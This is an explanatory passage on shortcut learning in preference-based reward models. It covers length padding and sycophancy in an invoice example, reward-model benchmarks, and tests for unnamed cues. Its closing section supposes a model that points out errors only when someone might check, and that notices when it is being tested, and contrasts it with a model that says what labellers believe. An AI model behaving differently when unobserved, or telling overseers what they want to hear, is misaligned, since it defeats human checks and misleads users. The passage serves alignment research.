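Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested their training method on reward models and on language models trained with those reward models. The method made the reward models more accurate on tasks unlike those in training, and the language models relied less on shortcuts.

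### An audit of the invoice set

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 pairs about invoices, and the user's total is wrong in every one. Of these pairs, 900 are confounded, 60 are near-misses and 40 are opposed. A reward model trained on them gets 93% of 200 held-out pairs right. Only about eight of those 200 pairs are opposed, so the model could get all eight wrong and still score 93%.

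The surface-feature test would have revealed the problem before training. Length alone predicts the winner in all 900 confounded pairs, none of the opposed pairs and half of the near-misses, for an overall accuracy that is also 93%.

The developer now writes 200 new pairs of each kind, plus 200 near-misses in which the user's total is right. The score gap in the table is the better reply's score minus the worse one's. The accuracies assume that the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

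| Test pairs | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded, user's total wrong | +2.0 | 98% |
| Near-miss, user's total wrong | +0.6 | 73% |
| Opposed, user's total wrong | −0.8 | 21% |
| Near-miss, user's total right | −0.2 | 42% |

Padding the better reply raises the gap from 0.6 to 2.0, and padding the worse one lowers it to −0.8, so the padding is worth 1.4 points. The 0.6 might seem to measure candour, but the last row suggests otherwise. Let $v$ be the points a reply earns when its verdict fits the invoices, and $u$ the points it earns for contradicting the user, whatever the invoices add up to. Then

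$$v + u = 0.6, \qquad v - u = -0.2$$

which gives $v = 0.2$ and $u = 0.4$. The model has learned to prefer long replies and, to a lesser extent, replies that contradict the user. Padding counts seven times as much as being right.

A tempting repair is to add 860 pairs in which the user is right and a short confirmation beats a long contradiction. Longer and shorter replies would then win equally often. However, the longer reply would still nearly always win when the total is wrong, so the model could learn to use length in one direction for wrong totals and in the other for right ones. Length has to be balanced separately for each:

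| | Longer reply is better | Shorter reply is better | Same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's total wrong | Keep 250 of the 900 | Keep 40, add 210 | Keep 60 |
| User's total right | Add 250 | Add 250 | Add 60 |

This takes 770 new pairs. Discarding 650 confounded pairs probably does little harm if they all concern similar invoices. The developer then retrains the model from the original starting point and repeats the tests on new pairs. If padding no longer matters but accuracy on both kinds of near-miss stays around 50%, the model may be unable to add up the invoices, and more pairs about candour won't fix that.

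### What reward-model benchmarks measure

RM-Bench and reWordBench test resistance to surface features. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests whether a reward model recognises good answers. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

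For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the benchmark uses a form of the score-shift test. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers.

The best model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a reward model with eight billion parameters scored 69.5% on RewardBench 2 and 73.0% on RM-Bench. The RM-Bench score averages the Easy, Normal and Hard results, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on style.

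### Do the scores predict how trained models behave?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance in practice depends on how developers use the model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several replies and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 replies per prompt, and the results correlated strongly with RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). The link may be weaker in specialised areas. *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 for counselling dialogues, but the correlation was not quite statistically significant.

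Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-N. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models and found that very low benchmark scores went with poor results. But reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good language models. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they were built from a different model family than the language model being trained. A likely reason for the difference from best-of-N is that reinforcement learning keeps changing the language model's replies, and can move them towards kinds that the benchmark didn't include.

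Earlier benchmarks had the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and later performance, but they tested only four reward models and the result was not significant (p = 0.07). They also found that reward models with higher Hard scores on chat questions produced language models that depended less on style, which is closer to what a developer of the invoice set wants to know.

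Accuracy is a limited test partly because it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and others help. Weighting mistakes by their likely harm usually improved predictions of performance after training, though these could still be weak. *R-Align* instead gives a reward model credit only when its choice is correct and its written reasons are sound. On one dataset, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training, while accuracy alone was a poor predictor.

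Given these results, it makes sense to use benchmarks to rule out weak reward models, then choose among the rest with short training runs and the reversed-cue tests above.

### Cues nobody has named

All the tests that change or reverse a cue require someone to think of that cue first. The OLMo pairs described earlier made the model more sycophantic, and only testing the trained model revealed this.

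A developer can look for unknown cues by having the model write hundreds of replies to a prompt and reading those with the highest scores. Srivastava and colleagues note that rare surface features typically appear when there are many replies. If several of the top replies about the invoices open with the same odd phrase, the developer has a new cue to test.

Training can also reduce reliance on cues that nobody has listed. Wu and colleagues penalised a reward model for scoring a reply and its paraphrase differently, in effect treating the two as an equal-value pair. On chat questions, changes other than paraphrasing then lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 15.9 points for a model trained in the usual way. However, its accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

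### Situations nobody can stage

Some rules differ only in situations that are hard to test. Suppose one model always points out errors, and another does so only when someone might check the figures. They behave differently only when nobody is checking, but a developer who tests them is checking. The developer can make the test look unobserved, but the result then depends on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

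A model that tells the truth and a model that says what a labeller would believe also give different answers only when the labeller is wrong. A developer can test which of the two a model has learned to do by asking it questions whose answers the developer knows and the labellers don't. This test doesn't work for questions that nobody can answer yet, because the developer can't check the replies.

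Wang and colleagues say that their target, style, was convenient because a benchmark can vary it while keeping the content fixed, whereas sycophancy is probably harder to separate from real quality. When a user's total is right, agreeing with it is also correct, so any edit that removes the agreement makes the reply worse.
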